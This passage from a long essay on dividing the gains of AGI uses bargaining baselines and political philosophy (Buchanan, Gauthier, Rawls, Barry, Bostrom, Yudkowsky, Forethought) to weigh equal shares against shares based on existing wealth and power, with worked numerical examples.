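In Mohseni's terms, γ was high, since a single order took a company's best products off the market for more than two weeks. But the executive branch held this leverage, so whether it helps the public depends on what the public can make the government do.

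Voters used their own leverage on November 3, when they favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, among other limits, and rejected 13 measures that would have favoured data centres. At least nine of the votes were non-binding. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists water, electricity, land and noise among voters' worries, so the results don't show that voters were demanding a share of AI's profits.

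Mohseni's chokepoint result suggests that this leverage is limited, since a developer that one town turns away can try the next. Because towns are interchangeable suppliers of sites, they become a chokepoint only if most of them refuse or a whole state acts. Ohio might act. Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71% of the state's residents favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

A ban also brings in no money. Voters in Perry, Ohio, instead required developers of very large data centres to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. Bonatesta lists only one measure of that kind among the 27 that passed.

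## Choosing the baseline from which gains are measured

Whether Ben gained or lost depended on the baseline, and the same is true of any promise that AGI will leave everyone better off. Arguments about dividing resources use at least five baselines:

- *Failed talks, threats included*: what each party would have if negotiations broke down and each then did whatever it could to the other.
- *No gains from coercion*: what each party would have without a deal if neither could profit by taking or damaging what the other has.
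- *Never having met*: what each party would have had if the other had never existed.
- *The year before AGI*: what each party had just before machines took over most work.
- *Equal division*: the same amount for each.

### The same 100 units from five starting points

The company and the public can still produce 100 units a year together, or 40 and 10 separately. But suppose the company is now strong enough to seize the public's power stations if talks fail, which would leave it with 60 units and the public with none.

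If the company and the public had never dealt with each other, the company would have made only 10 units without the public's grid, engineers and customers. The public would have made 20, because it would have kept industries it closed when the company's services became cheaper. In the year before AGI, the company had 20 units and the public had 50, mostly from wages.

With equal bargaining power and linear payoffs, Nash's rule gives each side its baseline plus half the surplus. In the table, the company's amount comes first. The last column compares the company's amount with the 60 units it could get by refusing.

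| Baseline | Amounts at the baseline | Surplus | Split | Company, against refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed talks, threats included | 60 / 0 | 40 | 80 / 20 | +20 |
| No gains from coercion | 40 / 10 | 50 | 65 / 35 | +5 |
| Never having met | 10 / 20 | 70 | 45 / 55 | −15 |
| The year before AGI | 20 / 50 | 30 | 35 / 65 | −25 |
| Equal division | 50 / 50 | 0 | 50 / 50 | −10 |

The public gets between 20 and 65 units depending on the baseline, even though the parties, the resources and the rule are the same in every row. The choice of baseline therefore largely determines the outcome before anyone applies the formula. Philosophers who derive justice from an imagined contract face the same choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a description of the "initial situation" serves as the disagreement point in their theories.

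The last row treats the company and the public as two equal parties. If the company's owners were 1% of the population, equal shares per person would give them 1 unit, not 50.

### Baselines in the past

Most people probably use the year before AGI as their baseline when they ask whether AI has made them better off. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how growth changes the incentives for conflict, also uses the present as its baseline, describing futures in which almost everyone is better off than now and almost nobody is worse off. When the total is fixed, one party can gain only at another's expense, but growth lets both gain.

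As total output grows, the public needs a smaller share of it to reach this baseline. Suppose AGI raises output to 10,000 units. The public then needs only 50 of them, or 0.5%, to be as well off as before. The company could keep the other 99.5% without making anyone worse off.

Using the same baseline as the starting point for Nash's rule gives a very different answer. The company would get 4,985 units and the public 5,015, because the old holdings are now tiny compared with the surplus. A proposal to "start from what people had before AGI" could therefore mean a nearly even split or a minimum close to zero, depending on how the baseline is used. A baseline that includes threats keeps affecting the split if the company's power grows with the economy. If the company could take 6,000 of the 10,000 units and leave the public nothing, Nash's rule would give it 8,000.

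Nobody can observe the never-met baseline. An AI company that trained its models on the public's writing might have made nothing without the public. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints*, quotes the philosopher John Rawls rejecting any adjustment of people's benefits based on estimates of how much better off they are than if they had never belonged to society.

Measuring gains from where the parties would be if they had never met can reveal a loss that the disagreement point hides. Mohseni notes that a deal can leave the weaker party better off than failed talks would, yet worse off than if the two had never met.

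### Starting from anarchy

In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan defends a starting point close to the table's first row. He imagines two people who want the same scarce good and live without law. Each puts effort into taking and guarding the good until more effort would not be worth the gain. Buchanan calls the resulting holdings the "natural distribution", and they may be very unequal. Both people can then gain by agreeing to disarm and respect each other's holdings, because they no longer waste effort on attack and defence. In this account, property rights begin with that agreement.

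Someone who is bad at producing and good at stealing would lose from a rule that each person keeps what they make, so the producer would first have to hand over some goods to get their agreement. If one person is far stronger, the agreement may amount to slavery, with the weak working for the strong in return for a little more than bare subsistence. Buchanan includes this case to make the theory fully general. Such an agreement meets the condition that both sides gain, because the baseline is a struggle that the weaker person would lose badly.

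"We start from here", Buchanan writes, because any agreed change has to begin with the rights people actually have. He doesn't claim that these rights are good. They become less secure as they move further from what people could expect from a new agreement. In his example, two people would get 10 and 2 units in anarchy, and they agree on 15 and 7. If the richer one later comes to believe that anarchy would now give each of them 6, that person may accept 13 and 9 to avoid losing more.

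AGI could push the same process in the opposite direction. If anarchy once gave each party 6 units, an agreement that added 5 to each would have left them with 11 each. If machines then shifted the natural distribution to 10 and 2, the weaker party would have reason to accept 7 or 8 units instead of 11. Measuring gains from anarchy therefore means accepting that a change in military or economic strength changes each side's baseline.

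### Excluding gains from coercion

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejects both Buchanan's starting point and the threat point used by John Harsanyi, where parties may hurt themselves to hurt each other more. He replaces them with a condition he calls the *proviso*, adapted from John Locke's requirement that people who take land leave "enough, and as good" for others. It forbids people from improving their own situation through an interaction that worsens someone else's, except to avoid becoming worse off themselves.

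According to Lehning, Gauthier counts someone as worse off if they have less than they could expect in your absence. Gauthier forbids making someone worse off but not failing to make them better off. The company's seizure of the power stations fails this test because the public would still have its stations if the company weren't there. The company therefore has to bargain from 40 units instead of 60, and the public's final amount rises from 20 to 35.

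The baseline is harder to choose in other cases. For example, the public might have 10 units if the company disappeared today, but 20 if it had never existed. Using 20 instead of 10 as the public's baseline would raise the public's share from 35 to 40 and lower the company's from 65 to 60.

Lost wages are also difficult to classify. When Ana's machines replaced Ben, he lost 10 units that he would never have earned without her, so by this test she only stopped making him better off. But if her machines undercut another employer and forced it to close, its workers would lose jobs they would have kept without her. Under a literal reading of the test, she would have made them worse off. Ordinary competition routinely causes such losses, so a usable version of the test would have to specify which losses count.

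What people may bring to the bargain also matters. Gauthier gives each person an exclusive right to their own body and mind, partly because nobody else could use these in that person's absence. That reason does not apply to a robot or a mine, which other people could use without its owner. He justifies private ownership of such things by arguing that it benefits everyone, because people specialise and trade for what they need. If AGI leaves most people with nothing to sell, that argument is weakest for the machines and resources that produce nearly everything.

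A strong party that wants reliable cooperation should give up its coerced gains before it bargains, because people who agree under pressure will break the agreement when they can. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), Gauthier imagines someone who seizes the products of his labour and then offers him a deal: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply."

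This argument is strongest when each side needs the other's willing cooperation. Gauthier acknowledges that ideology, entrenched history or differences in technology may sustain cooperation without the proviso, though he thinks such cooperation tends to be unstable. AGI could create an exceptionally large difference in technology. If the company's machines do the work and guard its sites, the public's unwillingness to comply may do the company very little harm.

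### Rawls and Barry on threats

*Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes a passage from *Justice as Fairness* in which Rawls says that "threat advantage" is no basis for political justice. Rawls says the same of political power, wealth and native endowments. He thinks a fair agreement on society's basic rules has to remove the bargaining advantages that build up over time.

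Gauthier lets people keep whatever advantage their talents give them. Lehning objects that people in Gauthier's theory never agree to this starting point, because each arrives with a "knapsack" of natural assets that are not open to negotiation. He suggests that they should first agree on what rights each brings, and then divide what they produce together.

In *Theories of Justice* (1989), the political philosopher Brian Barry contrasts theories of justice as mutual advantage with theories of justice as impartiality. He begins with the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite's example of two neighbours separated by a thin wall, Luke, who plays the piano, and Matthew, who plays the trumpet. Each would most like to play alone, but Matthew would rather both played at once than neither, while Luke would prefer silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play every evening, since the clash would bother Luke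 more than him. Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew about three evenings in five simply because he minds the noise less.

Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/ Justice 128* summarises Barry's objection that an agreement can be stable and benefit both sides but still be unjust, because the weaker side may accept it only for lack of a better alternative. According to Times Higher Education's *Liberty, neutrality, equity* (1997), a principle passes Barry's own test if nobody could reasonably reject it as the basis for an informed, unforced agreement. The public could reasonably reject a principle that rewards the company for being able to seize power stations, so the 80–20 split fails the test.

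Barry's test is less helpful in choosing among the remaining rows. The public might reject 65 and 35 because automation, not its own choices, has left it with so little to fall back on. The company might reject 35 and 65 because it built the machines. Impartiality mainly helps us rule out baselines, whereas a bargaining rule gives an exact number once someone supplies a baseline.

Impartiality has one advantage if machines replace human work. Barry's argument for treating people fairly doesn't depend on needing them, so it would still apply to a company that no longer needed the public. But it would persuade only a company that cared about being fair.

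### Protecting the fallback with boundaries

In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch approaches the problem from bargaining theory. Threats can change the disagreement point, but so can the response to them. In a business negotiation, someone who declines an offer can go home, but someone who makes a serious threat may be arrested. A party has a fixed fallback only if it can walk away to somewhere safe.

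Critch proposes using *boundaries* to determine that fallback, the disagreement point. A boundary separates a living system from its surroundings, like a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard, a firewall or a national border. Critch would first ask whether a strong physical barrier already exists. If not, the next question is whether a social convention protects the boundary. If there is no such convention, one can ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which side they would be on.

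If walls or laws reliably protected the public's power stations, the company's fallback would return to 40 and the public's to 10. The public's final amount would rise from 20 to 35 units, so the public would come out ahead by giving up fewer than 15 units a year for that protection.

Critch's third question can help identify a fair baseline, but an imagined agreement won't stop a company that is ready to seize the stations. Boundaries also protect only what is already inside them, so the public would keep its 10 units but would not recover the wages that used to come from outside. Most resources in space have no recognised boundaries, so the parties would first have to draw them.

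In a comment on the essay, Vladimir Nesov suggests that after a boundary fails, the parties could bargain again from behind tighter, less comfortable boundaries. Each further breakdown would escalate the conflict further. A public that lost its power stations, for example, might next bargain to keep its farms and homes.

### Starting from equal shares

With equal division as the baseline, the table has no surplus because the two shares of 50 use up the total. If both sides value every unit equally, any change benefits one at the other's expense. Both can gain only if they want different things or can produce more.

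Suppose half of the 100 units is energy on Earth and half is energy in space. An equal division gives each side 25 units of each. The company values a unit in space twice as much as one on Earth, and the public has the opposite preference. Each side's share is worth 75 by its own measure. If the company takes all the energy in space and the public takes all the energy on Earth, each share is worth 100.

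Production can also create a surplus. If the two sides can make 120 units by pooling the machines and land they already own, Nash's rule gives each side 60. Rawls allows unequal shares for a related reason. Larger rewards for some people can increase production enough that even those who get least are better off than under equality.

### The missing 10 units

The company can get 60 units by refusing any deal, and its equal share is 50. It would therefore lose 10 units by accepting the equal baseline, even if that baseline is fair. If its owners were 1% of the population and everyone received the same share, they would get 1 unit and lose 59.

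A fair split doesn't always have this problem. The no-coercion baseline gives the company 65 units, 5 more than it gets by refusing. The company would prefer 80, but any amount between 60 and 100 is better for it than no deal. Within that range, the parties could settle on a split they accept as fair, without anyone overpowering the company. Buchanan similarly argues that two people may settle on the rule that each keeps what they produce because it is simple and familiar, provided that both do better than they would in anarchy.

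If the company can get 60 units by refusing, it will accept a smaller share only if something else makes up the difference or reduces what it gets by refusing. When the difference is 10 units, persuasion is enough if the owners value living under a fair division at more than that.

Enforcement works by making refusal less attractive. A penalty of 40 units is enough if the company thinks the chance of being penalized is more than one in four. Protecting the power stations would also work, because the company would then get only 40 units by refusing. It would still bargain for more than 50, however.

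The parties could also agree early, before the company can seize anything. At that point, 50 units is 10 more than the company would get by refusing. But once the company is strong enough to take 60, it has a reason to break the agreement, so someone will have to enforce it.

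## Arguments for giving everyone an equal claim

A company that would lose 10 units under an equal division needs a reason to accept it. Advocates of equal claims offer several, though not all of them justify shares of the same size. They argue that everyone bears the risk of building AGI, and that nobody made the stars, so nobody has a special claim to them. Rivals might also agree on equal shares more easily than on any other rule, and wealth spread among many people could pay for things that a single owner would never buy.

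### What common-good principles promise

In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle" for AI that greatly exceeds human intelligence. Under this principle, people should develop such AI "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and to serve widely shared ethical ideals, according to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter.

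One of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles from 2017 is that AI technologies should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) collected reactions to it. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, read it as an announcement that the technology won't be the private property of whoever develops it first, made before anyone knows who that will be. John Havens, who directed an engineering association's programme on AI ethics, worried that people would benefit only as far as they could afford to. He wanted to add that differences in wealth should not matter.

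The 1979 Moon Agreement, which covers resources throughout the solar system except on Earth, provides for "equitable sharing" of the benefits among the states that join. The United States, Russia and China have not joined.

None of these texts by itself implies equal shares. In the economy that grew to 10,000 units, a public that used to have 50 would benefit from getting 51, and the company would keep 9,949. That division fits both Bostrom's wording and the Asilomar wording, which covers how many people benefit but not how much each gets. The Moon Agreement's "equitable" is a stricter standard, but the agreement gives special consideration to both the needs of developing countries and the efforts of countries that contributed to exploration. Both are reasons for unequal amounts, and the shares would go to states rather than people.

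Patrick Lin, a philosopher whom Conn interviewed, objects that a rule that aims to benefit as many people as possible could justify severely harming a few if everyone else gained enough. An equal claim held by each person as a right would give those few some protection, but it needs a separate argument.

### Everyone bears the risk

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If someone builds a superintelligence that destroys humanity, she will die too, although she took no part in the project and nobody asked for her consent. They argue that she is therefore entitled, in fairness, to "some commensurate portion of the benefits" if things go well.

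Someone who suffers harm can normally claim damages afterwards, but this doesn't help if the victim is dead or the culprit can't pay. Under the proposed "Risk Compensation Principle", policymakers should therefore consider compensating people for the risk itself. Extinction would kill everyone, so everyone's exposure is roughly the same, which seems to support equal shares.

But compensation for a risk depends on the size of the risk and doesn't grow with the gains. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and people would accept a 0.1% chance of death for $10,000. At that rate, each person is owed $100,000. Shulman estimated that $44 billion worth of work per person per year could be available after AGI, and $100,000 is about 72 seconds of that. People would also be owed different amounts if each could name a price, because rich people generally demand more money than poor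 people for taking the same risk.

One reply is that a price makes sense only for someone who is free to refuse it, and the girl isn't. She is more like an investor whose money someone has put into a risky venture without asking. Investors get a share of the profits instead of a fee, and since each person has staked one life, their shares would be equal. This is a better argument for equal shares than compensation is, but the developers have staked years of work and a lot of capital as well as their lives. If stakes determine shares, the fact that everyone has staked a life justifies dividing only part of the proceeds equally.

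Bostrom and colleagues ask only for a reasonable degree of compensation or benefit-sharing, and count continuity with existing wealth and power as a separate aim. They also warn against discouraging people from taking useful risks. An inventor who has to pay for every danger an invention creates, but earns nothing from the good it does for strangers, may have worse incentives than one who neither pays nor earns. Their principle covers at least everyone alive during the dangerous transition, but people born later would need another basis for a claim.

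Uncertainty about who will build advanced AI is another reason to share equally. Most people value each extra unit of wealth less than the one before, so they would gain from agreeing in advance, as with insurance, that whoever wins will share with the rest. Suppose ten countries each have a 10% chance of winning 100 units, and satisfaction rises with the square root of what a country gets. Each country's expected satisfaction is 0.1 × √100 = 1 if the winner keeps everything and √10, or about 3.2, if each is guaranteed 10 units, so all ten should prefer to share equally.

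That changes if one country can see that it is ahead. If it has a 50% chance of winning, it values the gamble as much as a guaranteed 25 units, so it will reject an equal share of 10. Insurance supports equal shares only while the parties' chances are roughly equal.

Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. This is a good argument for guaranteeing everyone some control over their own circumstances, but it doesn't help much in deciding who should control the rest.

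### Resources that nobody made

In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), the political writer Thomas Paine argued that uncultivated land was the common property of the human race. In his view, a farmer who improves a field owns the improvement but owes the community rent for the land. Paine wanted a tax on inheritances to pay everyone 15 pounds at age 21 and 10 pounds a year from age 50.

The philosopher Hillel Steiner extends this idea to the whole world in *An Essay on Rights* (1994). In Steiner's theory, people own themselves and the fruits of their labour, but everyone has a right to an equal share of the value of natural resources. Those who hold more than their share owe the difference to a global fund, from which everyone else can collect. *Splitting the Sun Equally* applies much the same rule to sunlight.

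This argument doesn't depend on anyone's need or on the danger of AGI. It applies unusually well to space because no one has worked on a distant star, while almost every field on Earth has a long history of work, purchase and conquest.

If nobody made a star, nobody has a special claim to it, but that doesn't settle whether everyone owns it equally or nobody owns it until someone puts it to use. Robert Nozick argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people may take unowned things as long as this leaves nobody worse off than if those things had stayed free for anyone to use. People who could never have reached a star lose nothing when someone else claims it, so on this view the owner may owe them nothing.

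A defender of equal claims can reply to "seizers keepers" that owning a star requires everyone else to stay away from it, perhaps for billions of years. People whose only failing was to arrive a few months late have no obvious reason to accept that duty unless they get something in return, and an equal share would give them something. This seems a good reply, but it shows only that the latecomers are owed something. To show that they are owed an equal share, the defender must also argue that nobody has a better claim than anyone else.

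The philosopher Michael Otsuka argues in *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003) that people may take unowned resources only if they leave enough for everyone else to take an equally good share. Shares are equally good if they give people the same opportunity for a good life, so someone with a severe disability could claim more than someone without one. When the members of a generation die, they must also return to the unowned stock resources at least as valuable as those they took. If people came to live for millions of years, this return would be delayed by that long.

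A second difficulty is that a star is worth nothing without the probes and solar collectors to use it. Under Paine's approach, the builders would keep what their machines contribute and pay rent on the rest. Suppose a site yields 100 units and the machines cost 30, including a normal profit. If several companies can reach the site, competition should push their bids close to 70, and everyone can share that money equally. But if only one company can reach it, that company may get the site for almost nothing. Equal claims to the rent are then worth very little, unless people wait to sell the site until other companies can reach it.

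The argument also covers only natural resources. People made the chips, robots and AI models, so the argument supports a public claim to the land and energy these machines use, but not to the machines. It would therefore matter less in the first years after AGI than later, when most of the economy's resources might come from space.

### A rule that rivals could agree on

If whoever builds AGI first can take everything, developers have a reason to hurry and neglect safety. Agreeing on a division in advance would reduce what the winner gains, but rivals would need to find a division they could all accept.

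Yudkowsky (2004) proposes in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a superintelligence's goal should be to do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would take everyone's wishes into account. Yudkowsky says that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else", and also wants to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's initial instructions.

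Yudkowsky imagines a man called Dennis who believes that fairness requires that he own the world. Yudkowsky asks what the rest of us would advise a programmer to do if the programmer deleted each adviser's own name from the advice. We have no reason to recommend Dennis, and we can't recommend ourselves. Yudkowsky then imagines religious terrorists who are building an AI and want to avoid a terrible mistake. They ask what they would advise an atheist in the same position to do. They can't expect him to count only believers' wishes, so the best they can do is tell him to count everyone's, and they should follow the same advice.

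Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on an AI alignment reference site, calls giving everyone an equal claim a Schelling point, a solution people settle on because it stands out to everyone. Someone who wants the AI to follow her wishes instead of her neighbour's must persuade everyone else that hers would serve them better. It's easier for them all to agree to count everybody. The article limits "everybody" to people now alive, partly because animals and the dead can't withdraw their support from the project. It includes infants and tribes who have never heard of AI, since ignoring them would be unkind, their relatives might object, and a simple boundary is easier to defend.

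Yudkowsky proposes giving people equal influence over an AI, and a similar argument supports giving them equal shares of resources. Equal influence doesn't guarantee equal shares, because a majority could still vote to assign most of the resources to itself. Anyone can check whether a division gives each person the same amount, and "one person, one vote" has made the idea familiar. Making one exception would also lead to demands for more. Once investors get extra shares for their money, other people will ask for extra shares on behalf of the poor, the unborn, their ancestors or animals, and each group may refuse to join until it gets its way.

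A commenter on the Arbital article disputes that equal weights stand out. A rich person could propose weights based on current influence, a traditionalist could include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children could include future generations. If the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural approach would be to give each party enough influence that it has no reason to fight. Equal weights give a reason to fight to nearly every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the plan needs.

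A small calculation shows that the objection is serious. Suppose two companies are racing for control of 100 units. The race has a 20% chance of destroying everything, and otherwise each company is equally likely to win, so each can expect 40 units on average. If a company's owners make up 1% of the population, equal shares would give them 1 unit. For both companies to accept a deal instead of racing, it would have to give each of them at least 40 units, leaving at most 20 for everyone else.

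Equal shares would remove the reason to race if something already bound the winner to accept one, because the winner would get 1 unit like everyone else. Owners might also agree to equal shares voluntarily if 1 unit gave them nearly everything they wanted, since racing gives them only a 40% chance of getting anything. Otherwise, the simplicity of equal shares doesn't make up for what owners would lose.

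A few heads of government and company executives seem much more likely to negotiate an ad hoc deal, with larger shares for those who have more leverage. It is hard to think of any major bargain in which the parties gave everyone in the world equal weight. Even democracies often don't give their own citizens equal weight. In the United States Senate, for example, Wyoming has as many seats as California.

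The best reply is that an ad hoc deal might never get finished. Each special term gives somebody a reason to hold out for a better one, and the parties may keep racing while they argue. If they could lose everything by failing to agree, they might do better to accept a simple rule than to quarrel over the details. A simple rule is also easier to verify if an AI's instructions put the division into effect. Equality may also be the demand that unites the most people who have no seat at the negotiations. This gives them a reason to campaign for it, but it doesn't explain why the negotiators would agree.

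Giving everyone equal influence can also be dangerous. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with pointing out a problem with bargaining from a baseline in which each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and such a hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the other 99%, the baseline is then worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. The 1% could demand all the resources in return for doing no harm, and the others would gain by agreeing. Equal shares of resources would have a similar flaw if owners could use them however they liked, so equal claims would need limits on use.

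### Paying for what everyone values a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an argument for spreading ownership, based on what the owners could do together. A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. They benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it.

Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can use it privately, for example to run simulations of themselves, or fill it with happy civilisations, which all million owners value. Each owner values a galaxy of happy civilisations a thousandth as much as a galaxy they use privately. If private use is worth 1 to an owner, giving it up alone brings that owner only 0.001, so nobody does it. If everyone does it, each owner gives up 1 and gets a million times 0.001, or 1,000. All of them gain, though they are as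 selfish as before.

Someone who owned all million galaxies would have no such opportunity, because private use would be worth 1,000,000 to them and the shared good only 1,000. With several owners, anyone who held more than 1,000 galaxies would be better off with no deal than with one in which everyone gave up all their galaxies. So in this example the argument supports capping each holding at a thousandth of the total, but gives no reason to make holdings below that cap equal.

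Forethought also works through a case with 10 billion people and $100 trillion. People value basic goods less and less as they get more of them. They value each extra dollar spent on private projects the same as the last, and 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

| Who controls the money | Basic goods | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
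| Everyone equally, without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone equally, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If 10 billion people agree to contribute equally, each dollar a person gives up puts $10 billion into the shared good. For someone who values private goods 5 billion times as much as shared ones, that is worth twice as much as spending the dollar on private projects. At that ratio, nobody would want the deal with fewer than 5 billion people. Forethought considers it quite plausible that the ratio will be a few thousand or a few million, and somewhat plausible that it will reach a few billion, so the number of owners needed to make the deal worthwhile is just as uncertain.

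If the owners can't coordinate, they lose the gain from funding the shared good. Suppose 999,999 of the million galaxy owners fund it. The last owner gets 1,000 by joining them, but 1,000.999 by keeping a galaxy for private use. Every owner has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, each ends up with 1.

A contract could make every contribution depend on the others. If it takes effect only when all million owners sign, one stubborn or confused person can block it. If 90% is enough, each owner may hope that the others will reach the threshold without them. In this example, signing is worthwhile only if a signature is decisive at least once for every 900 times it is unnecessary. Forethought models such contracts and finds that they usually fail in populations from thousands to tens of millions, unless the gains are extremely large. A small payment to signers if the contract fails doesn't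 help much, because free riders hope it will succeed without them.

Advanced technology could make the problem worse. Someone who expects to be offered such a contract might alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared good. The organisers would then leave that person out, and the others would pay. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for. Giving a million owners complete control over their own galaxies would be a poor way to fund shared goods, even if their holdings were equal.

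Spreading ownership can even reduce funding for shared goods if private wants have a limit. Suppose 1,000 units are available, each person wants only 1 unit for private use, and each values a unit spent on the shared good a thousandth as much as that private unit. A single owner would keep 1 unit and spend 999 on the shared good. A hundred equal owners would keep 100 units between them and spend 900, even if they could coordinate. So limited wants weaken this argument, although they would make the two racing companies more willing to accept equal shares. And if people always spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on moral causes, as many seem to do today, the number of owners doesn't affect the total spent on those causes.

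A large group might agree to fund something harmful, such as punishing wrongdoers far too harshly. People might also prefer to coordinate with a smaller group. A nationalist who values benefits to the nation 100 times as much as benefits to the world would get ten times as much from a deal with a billion compatriots as from one with all 10 billion people. Forethought still expects coordination to do more good than harm, because most people's values don't directly oppose one another.

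## Arguments for following existing wealth and power

Predicting that resources will go to the powerful is different from arguing that they should. Someone can expect the company to end up with 80 of the 100 units and still think that 50 would be fair. Wealth and power can also belong to different people. A retired investor may own a large part of an AI company but be unable to defend a single data centre, while a general may command an army and own very little. Which of them does well depends on whether force or existing property settles the division.

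Most defenders of unequal shares have lawful wealth in mind, and few think an army deserves whatever it can seize. But the prediction that power will shape the division still matters when we decide what to aim for, because a fair plan that the powerful would wreck may leave everyone with less than an unequal plan that the powerful would accept.

### Continuity with the present

Bostrom and colleagues describe two ways AGI could upset the present distribution. The first is concentration, in which wealth or influence becomes more unequal, until in the extreme case one person owns everything. The second is permutation, in which people's future positions depend less on their present ones. They think extreme versions of both are more likely during the transition to advanced AI than in ordinary times. The first developer might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control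 of everything even if all the others opposed it. Rapid technical change could ruin some fortunes and create others. Automated surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the elite or the public.

There are modest reasons to want wealth and power to stay with those who now hold them. A person may hold a social contract theory that condemns changes in who holds them, or may expect to lose from such changes. If fortunes were only reshuffled, with everyone drawing a name from an urn and taking over that person's wealth, the poor would gain on average, but the gap between rich and poor would stay the same. People who want to help the poor usually want to narrow that gap.

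Continuity therefore counts against equal shares, but also against letting the company take nearly everything. In the year before AGI, the company had 20 units of income and the public had 50. Keeping those proportions would give the public about 71 of the 100 units, far more than bargaining would. An owner who appeals to continuity has to explain why it applies to income from capital but not to income from wages.

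A more practical argument is that people with a lot to lose can fight back. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) worries that a project which shuts out rival powers would push them to compete at all costs or resort to "desperate acts of sabotage". Suppose a project will produce 100 units, and a rival state has a 30% chance of destroying it. The project is then worth 70 units on average, so its owners would gain by giving the rival anything less than 30 units to leave it alone.

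This is a strong reason to consider the position of anyone who can do serious damage. But acting on it doesn't protect the girl in Azerbaijan, who can't do any, and it rewards states that build up the capacity for sabotage before the talks begin.

### Divisions that need little policing

If every party gets at least as much as it could take, nobody gains by breaking the agreement. A company that could get 60 units by refusing a deal would keep to one that gave it 65 of 100 units, even if nobody monitored it. Holding it to 50 would require a credible threat of punishment, or several parties strong enough to check one another. Anyone who fears a body powerful enough to punish such a company has a reason to prefer the unequal split.

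The advantage of dividing resources according to strength lasts only as long as the balance of strength does, because a party that grows stronger will want to renegotiate, as in Buchanan's account. The parties could keep adjusting the split to match their strength, but then the weaker one could never count on any particular share. AGI might shift the balance several times within a few years.

The parties must also agree about who is strong. Suppose a fight would destroy 20 of the 100 units. If each side expects to end up with 40 after fighting, many splits are better for both than a fight. If each expects 55, no split will satisfy both, because together they want 110. The parties are more likely to misjudge each other's strength when they keep their best AI systems secret.

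Ordinary property is easy to protect for a different reason, since most owners couldn't defend their holdings by force. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, discusses an argument that property rights are a stable way for people to coordinate. An owner has a reason to oppose the seizure of someone else's factory, because a government that takes one factory may take another. But this would protect equal holdings too, once people had them, so it is a reason to be careful about overturning any established system of ownership, whether or not its original division was fair.

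### Returns for those who took the risk

Founders and investors put years of work and a lot of money into AI companies under laws that let them keep the profits after tax. Seizing those profits once a company succeeds would go back on the terms they relied on. Other investors would also see that the same might happen to them, which matters if the economy still needs people to risk their savings on new projects.

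The incentive argument justifies only the return needed to attract the investment. Suppose investors put $1 billion into a company with a 10% chance of success. They break even on average if success pays $10 billion. If success pays $10 trillion, a 99% tax would still leave them $100 billion, for an average return of ten times their stake. They would have invested for that return, so the incentive argument gives no reason to let them keep the other $9.9 trillion.

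That conclusion depends on the chance of success. If it had been one in 10,000, the same $10 trillion would have been worth only $1 billion on average, and the tax would have stopped the investment. Nobody can reconstruct the odds exactly afterwards, which is a good reason to set the tax beforehand. Limits announced in advance don't seem to deter all investment. Bostrom mentions that some AI companies had profit caps in 2025, and that leading private developers had so far raised enough capital.

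Another argument is that the builders deserve the gains because they created them. But if a rival would have built AGI six months later, the winner only brought it forward by six months. That could be worth a great deal, especially to people whose lives are saved by AI-designed medicine in that time, but it is much less than everything AGI ever produces. The builders also exposed everyone else to danger without their consent. Some critics think this makes the builders' contribution negative, and object to any plan that rewards them with a larger share of the universe.

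A defender can reply that we don't apply this test to other investors, and that changing the rules afterwards for one unpopular group would be unfair. This is a fair objection to outright confiscation but a weaker one to higher taxes, because the law never guaranteed that tax rates would stay the same. The law also never guaranteed that an AI company's shareholders would own the stars.

### Letting anyone buy shares

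Bostrom's "open global investment" model would keep AGI development in companies that people around the world can invest in. In a preamble to a later version, he calls the model basically the status quo and says he is proposing it, without high conviction, so that it can be compared with other options.

In the fullest version, one American company sells shares to private citizens, pension funds and foreign governments, including rivals of the United States. Other versions have several companies or another host country. Some shares might carry one vote and others 10 or 1,000, so that control and profits could go to different people. Each country's holding might be capped at around 20%. The host government would still regulate the company and could stop it from releasing unsafe systems, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their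 shares.

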